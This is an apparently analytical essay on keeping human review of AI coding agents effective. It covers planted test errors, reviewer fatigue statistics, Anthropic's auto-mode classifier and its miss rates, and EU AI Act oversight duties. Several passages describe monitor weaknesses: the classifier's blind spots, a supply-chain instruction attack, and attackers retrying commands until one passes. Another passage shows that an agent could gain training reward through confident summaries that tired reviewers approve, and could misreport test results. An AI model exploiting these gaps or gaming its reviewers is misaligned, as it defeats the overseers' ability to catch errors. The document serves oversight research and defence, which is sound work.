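A fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Across students with and without feedback, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Without feedback, students improved only at finding the letter that was planted frequently. Those who received feedback also improved slightly at finding the letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets.

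Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result with imitation tumors. In one condition, two people independently examined each image. In the other, only one person examined each image, and reviewers used the time saved to examine extra images that all contained tumors. This raised the share of images with tumors from 4% to 44%. People found more of the tumors in the original images, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and people got no better at telling images with tumors from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

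The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues think their planted targets improved sensitivity, because hits rose without more false alarms. But people rarely mistake an L for a T, so a looser criterion could also have raised hits while adding few false alarms. Chen and Howe's tumors were easy to confuse with the background, so the same change in criterion produced more false alarms. Chen and Howe also planted far more fakes than airports do.

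For AI agents, a looser criterion may be useful even if sensitivity doesn't improve. Wrongly refusing a sound command usually delays a developer by a minute or two, while wrongly recalling a healthy woman after screening leads to further tests and worry. The lack of benefit for unplanted targets is more troubling, because an agent can go wrong in many more ways than a test designer will think of.

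### Planting an error in an agent's work

An agent's interface offers several places for a harmless fake:

| Where the reviewer looks | Possible fake error | What keeps it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The text shows a command that deletes a folder | The displayed command can't run, and the real one waits |
| Agent's summary | It reports that all tests passed when two failed | The true summary replaces it after the reviewer answers |
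| Finished code | A billing function ignores refunds | The defect is in a copy that no one can release |
| Running log | A line reports an upload to an unknown address | The line exists only on the screen |

Anthropic's experiment with swapped prompts used the first of these. In everyday work, the interface should reveal the fake as soon as the developer answers. If it waits even ten minutes, a developer who caught the "upload" may already have shut down a server or alerted colleagues. The message should point out the clue, such as the folder's name, and then show the real command so the developer can decide on it separately, just as TIP shows screeners the real bag.

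The software also has to keep the test out of the agent's conversation. Otherwise, the agent may treat the reviewer's refusal as an instruction and abandon a sound approach.

A single missed planted error is weak evidence that a reviewer has stopped reading. Suppose one reviewer in ten has stopped reading and catches 10% of planted errors, while the others catch 80%. After one miss, there is a 33% chance that the reviewer has stopped reading. That chance rises to 69% after two misses in a row and 91% after three.

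The first miss should therefore have mild consequences. The interface could explain the error, suggest a break and list the risky actions the developer has approved since last catching a fake, for rechecking. After two or three misses in a row, it could send risky actions to a colleague for the rest of the day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognize fatigue. A run of misses would help organizations decide when to rotate.

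### How many planted items are enough?

If a reviewer catches a fraction *Ĥ* of *n* planted errors, a standard 95% interval for the true catch rate, the Wilson interval, is:

[*Ĥ* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 √(*Ĥ*(1 − *Ĥ*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |
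| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 6% to 17% |

Ten planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most errors from one who catches almost none, but not a good reviewer from a mediocre one. A reviewer who catches all ten could still have a true catch rate as low as 72%.

A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, 3% of them fake, would see ten fakes in about seven working days and 100 in a little over three months. By then, the agent or the developer's habits may have changed. By pooling results from 20 developers, the company would have 100 within four days, five from each. It could then estimate how well the team catches errors, but not tell who needs help. Anthropic's experiment gave each of its 1,053 testers one fake, which puts the group's catch rate between about 12% and 16% but shows almost nothing about any one tester.

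Airport data lead to similar numbers. Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners to find how many each person needed for a reliable score. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 took 93 fakes per screener. If *k* is the number of times longer a test becomes, its reliability changes from *r*₁ to:

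*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a test almost four times as long, with about 360 fakes. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested.

By the last six months of the four-year study, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 fakes. Most screeners were now catching more than 90% of the fakes, so their scores differed less. Making fakes harder to detect can therefore be more useful than adding more.

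A catch rate should be read alongside the false alarm rate, *F*, because a developer who refuses every command catches every fake. Most real commands are sound, so the share of real commands that a developer refuses is a rough estimate of *F*. This estimate will be somewhat too high because developers also refuse commands when they change their minds.

### Recognizable fakes

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors, as some Stack Exchange users did with that site's tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images. About 34% looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

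This inflated scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but they appeared in only about one image in six. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

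Fake commands may be easier to recognize than fake guns. If a developer is fixing a web page and the agent proposes to erase a backup, the command stands out because it is unrelated to the task. A good fake would fit the task, for example by deleting the folder next to the one the developer wanted to clear. Designers also have to keep replacing fakes. The airport changed at least 10% of its images each year, yet hit rates still rose, perhaps partly because screeners had learned to recognize the images.

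### Fakes that differ from real failures

A more serious worry is that people will become good at catching the planted errors but no better at catching others. Becker and colleagues' experiment with Ts and Os supports this worry. They think varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in that category, but nobody has shown that this works for commands.

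Designers could plant copies of agents' real mistakes, especially ones that reviewers missed, and report the catch rate for each type. An overall rate of 80% could mean that reviewers catch 95% of deleted files but only 20% of altered tests. Occasional covert tests by outsiders, like those at airports, would help check whether the planted errors are too easy to catch.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever see TIP's fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake. When a developer refuses a real command, an agent's interface should therefore flag the command as a possible incident and prompt the developer to investigate, instead of only reporting that it wasn't a test.

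### Lost attention and trust

Planted errors take little of a developer's time if they are rare. If 3% of 50 daily prompts are planted, a developer sees one or two a day. The damage to trust is harder to estimate. An approval prompt is useful only if the developer believes that the command on the screen is the one that will run, and a planted error deliberately shows a command that won't run.

Telling developers about the tests in advance should help, and the tests can still work if they know. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted tumors and their purpose, and people still found more of the real tumors. Developers should also know that the software never plants an error during an emergency, when a minute spent on a planted error could do real harm.

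### Workplace surveillance

Managers can use the same log that shows when a team is tired to punish individuals for being tired. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their TIP scores. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2018) studied an Italian airport for two years and found that a change to TIP had unintended effects that could increase workers' resistance.

Punishing reviewers for missed errors is unpopular, and small samples also make it unfair. If a company warns anyone who catches fewer than seven of ten planted errors in a period, a reviewer who catches 80% on average would get a warning in about 12% of periods through bad luck alone. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended combining data until the sample is large enough.

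A company could show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer and give managers the team's pooled results. This would not work for an employer that has to remove unsafe reviewers, as an airport sometimes must. But most software teams have more use for knowing whether the interface works, which pooled results can show. Pooled results can also help a company set working hours. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which TIP logs showed that screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on.

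### Passive signs of attention

An employer can also look for inattention without planting errors, by recording how long reviewers take, whether they scroll to the end, and whether they open the files that a command would use. These signs cover every decision and don't deceive anyone, but they are hard to interpret.

Falling review time is the most obvious sign that reviewers are becoming less careful, but it can easily mislead because time and accuracy can change independently. The breast screening readers in England sped up over long sittings without catching significantly fewer cancers. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the share of targets found from 68% to about 76%, but students took no longer to decide that a display had no target.

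Extremely short review times are more informative than long ones. Most adults read about four words a second, so a developer who approves an unfamiliar 200-word script after two seconds hasn't read it. A developer who takes a long time may have been doing something else.

Planted errors can show what a passive sign, such as faster review, means for a particular team. Developers who spend less time on each prompt but still catch the same share of fakes have probably become more efficient, while those who also catch a smaller share have probably stopped reading. The software could plant an extra fake whenever someone speeds up sharply, to check whether they are still paying attention. The company would have to leave these extra fakes out of its estimate of the overall catch rate, because they test developers when they are most likely to miss an error.

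Passive measures can be more intrusive than planted errors, even though they involve no deception. Planted errors test one or two decisions a day, while a log of every click, pause and glance covers the whole working day. Recording only the time between each prompt and the reviewer's answer would reveal approvals made in two seconds without tracking everything else the reviewer does.

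## Automated reviewers and the legal duty to keep a human

Planted errors and response times can show that a reviewer has stopped reading, but not what to do about it. One proposal is to let a second model judge routine actions and leave the difficult ones to people. Mitchell and colleagues would instead redesign agents and workplaces so that people can review well. Critics of oversight laws argue that requiring human review can make a faulty system look safe.

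### How auto mode decides

The best argument for automated review is that people review badly when they are in the middle of other work. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands, while the human testers caught 13.6%.

Many of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo the edits later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode also suspends any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every `python` command, because it would let the riskiest actions bypass the classifier.

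The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages on an earlier version:

| | Sound actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
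|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches harm as often as it caught real overreach, only about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct. Adding the second stage would raise that to about 17%, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate on real overreach is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

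The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the contents because an attacker might hide instructions in them. Human reviewers, however, often rely on the agent's explanations.

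This design helps with the `npm test` prompt if the agent edited the test script earlier in the session, because the classifier has a record of the edit and instructions to judge what a command would really do. But if the script was already there, the classifier doesn't receive its contents.

The classifier must also determine whether the user authorized the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorized.

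When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts, or ends the process if it has no screen on which to show them. The user then takes over a session that has already gone wrong and that they may not have been watching, like Bainbridge's operator who is called in by an alarm. Anthropic's results don't include a catch rate for users in this position.

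### Results from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

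Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed. Developers working on a live database may have kept manual approval because a mistake could do serious damage, which would raise the figure for manual sessions even if the prompts worked well.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 24. If they flag 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the shares of flagged sessions that contain serious harm are 2.4% and 6.3%, although the two modes are equally safe. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

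Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate was measured partly on attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set it had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it fell to about 7.8% (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02), so most of the improvement carried over. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

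Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with approvals turned off, so auto mode can explain little of this result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automated review.

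Despite these results, including a human catch rate of 13.6%, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A developer reviewing one change they know is important is in a better position to catch an error than a tester answering their fiftieth routine prompt.

### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He objects that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results.

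Willison worries most about deliberate attacks. In his example, a software package includes an instruction to fetch some model files with a certain command before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but it runs a second package that steals whatever data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. The user asked for the tests, and the harmful code is in a package that the agent didn't write, so the classifier has little evidence of an attack.

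A low miss rate is also less reassuring against attackers. If auto mode misses 11% of accidental mistakes, it still stops most of them. But an attacker can keep testing commands until one gets through, then put it in a package that thousands of developers use.

Willison's example doesn't support going back to approval prompts, because a person would see the same innocent-looking command. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that has no password for the customer database can't leak the data in it, even if no one notices the attack. But someone has to decide what access each agent needs and configure it. Anthropic describes this approach as safe but "high-maintenance".

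Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also uses a classifier, but gives it more information. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier can open project files before it decides, so it can check what `python script.py` would run even if the agent didn't write the script. Reading these files also exposes the classifier to text that an attacker may have written, a risk that Anthropic's design reduces. It also might not help with Willison's package, because the harmful code may not be on the computer until the command runs.

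Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. The company tested it on 6,122 labeled examples from its own developers' sessions, along with invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't give a catch rate. Readers can't infer one from the 4% figure, just as they can't infer a human reviewer's catch rate from an approval rate.

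### Oversight that wears down the reviewer

Automated review leaves people with far fewer decisions to make. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than with manual approval. The remaining decisions are likely to be harder than average, and the people making them will have had less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of decline is already under way with today's agents. People who use agents heavily do less of the underlying work, so their skills fade, and those who answer many prompts stop reading them. In the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while keeping track of a multi-step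 plan.

They also describe a feedback loop that starts when tired reviewers approve work without examining it. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of the agent, training will favor whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

The catch rate, *H*, and the false alarm rate, *F*, show why this could matter. Suppose that an agent earns one point in training whenever a reviewer approves its work. Sound work earns an average of 1 − *F* points and bad work earns 1 − *H*, so:

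reward for doing sound work instead of bad work = (1 − *F*) − (1 − *H*) = *H* − *F*

The agent gains 0.75 points by getting the work right when an alert reviewer refuses 80% of bad work and 5% of sound work, but only 0.13 when a tired reviewer refuses 15% and 2%. A more confident summary that raised the tired reviewer's approval of bad work from 85% to 99% would gain the agent 0.14 points, slightly more than correcting the mistake would.

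Evidence for the steps of the loop is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch less as they review more | Some direct evidence, such as the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, though this compares different people |
| Developers reward agents for careless approvals | Developers commonly train models on human feedback and track how users respond, but the paper presents training on careless approvals as a possibility |
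| Training produces work that is easier to approve but no better | Indirect evidence from chatbots, since people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily |
| Such work makes reviewers less careful | Little direct evidence, though people in the Microsoft experiment who missed errors were more confident when they had the clearer display |

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", which seems right. They suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before using them in training.

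Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes to workplaces as well as interfaces. They say people should regularly do some of the work without AI, and nobody should review an agent if they benefit from approving what it does. The second rule would be hard to apply to coding agents, because the developer who answers the prompts is usually the person who wants the task finished. The paper collects these measures from research in several fields and does not test them together. Experiments on one of them, forcing reviewers to pause and think, have had mixed results.

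The paper is partly compatible with automated review, since it recommends automatically checking anything that doesn't require human judgment and limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can concentrate on fewer decisions. The main disagreement is over whether users keep their skills. Auto mode reduces the number of questions but does nothing to keep the user skilled enough to answer the ones that remain.

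### When a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that better support would be enough. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize that an official must be free to disagree with the machine, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

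Green argues that the research supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Officials who are free to disagree often do so in the wrong cases, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

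Green also argues that a reviewer who can't catch errors may be worse than none, because the reviewer's presence persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the software. Green points out a contradiction in this position, since there is no reason to use the software if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the worries about its accuracy remain if it is.

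The reviewer can also take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to buy and use the system more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

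He proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies justify in writing why it suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The public would then examine the evidence for the reviewer's error catch rate before the reviewer starts work, instead of after something has gone wrong.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. No one can check such a prediction when it is made, and the software may well be better at it than the official. A reviewer checking whether a command names the wrong database has an easier task, because the correct answer is available. Green also acknowledges that some designs help, including asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. His argument therefore supports requiring proof that people can oversee software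 in a particular case more strongly than it supports the claim that they can't. The same requirement can apply to an automated reviewer, and Anthropic has partly met it by publishing miss rates.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. An agent that screens job applicants could fall into these categories, but a coding agent that works on an ordinary website normally would not.

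The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to include suitable interface tools so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
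- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could use an automated reviewer for routine steps and still comply. But the overseers must be human, so a classifier can't replace them entirely. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control or asylum cases where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

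Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets them to start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

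Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers how providers manage quality. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines may clarify what counts as effective oversight.

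### Would a reviewer who clicks through be enough?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate or review time. On a narrow reading, a system complies if it has an override, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, even if the reviewer approves everything unread. The duties fall on the provider and the deployer, so a reviewer who does this commits no offense under the article.

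Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, reject the narrow reading. They argue that because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", a warning that doesn't work is not enough. This interpretation is more convincing, since a right to override the system is of little use if reviewers never check its output. On this view, a company whose reviewers habitually approve outputs without checking them would probably be in breach, and the fault could lie in either the provider's interface or the deployer's workloads. No court can settle the question until the rules apply.

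The law's emphasis on awareness is a weak point. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Developers who had heard about incidents involving agents were no more careful about approvals than those who hadn't.

Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act mentions the risk of trusting a system too much but not of trusting it too little. A provider could therefore encourage reviewers to reject recommendations more often. This would raise the catch rate but also cause more false alarms, and a qualified job applicant could lose an interview because a reviewer rejected a sound recommendation.

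Even on the stricter reading, a breach would be hard to prove. One bad approval doesn't show that the reviewer was biased, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. In a case about fairness, the parties may not agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine decision times for signs of inattention. An average of 1.2 seconds per case, like the one in Cigna's documents, would be strong evidence that nobody was reading. When decision times are less extreme, results from planted errors would be more informative.

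Approving AI recommendations without checking them could also cause legal problems under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already applies. It restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's output, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore give its staff a well-designed screen and proper training, as the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions if the staff approve whatever the software recommends.
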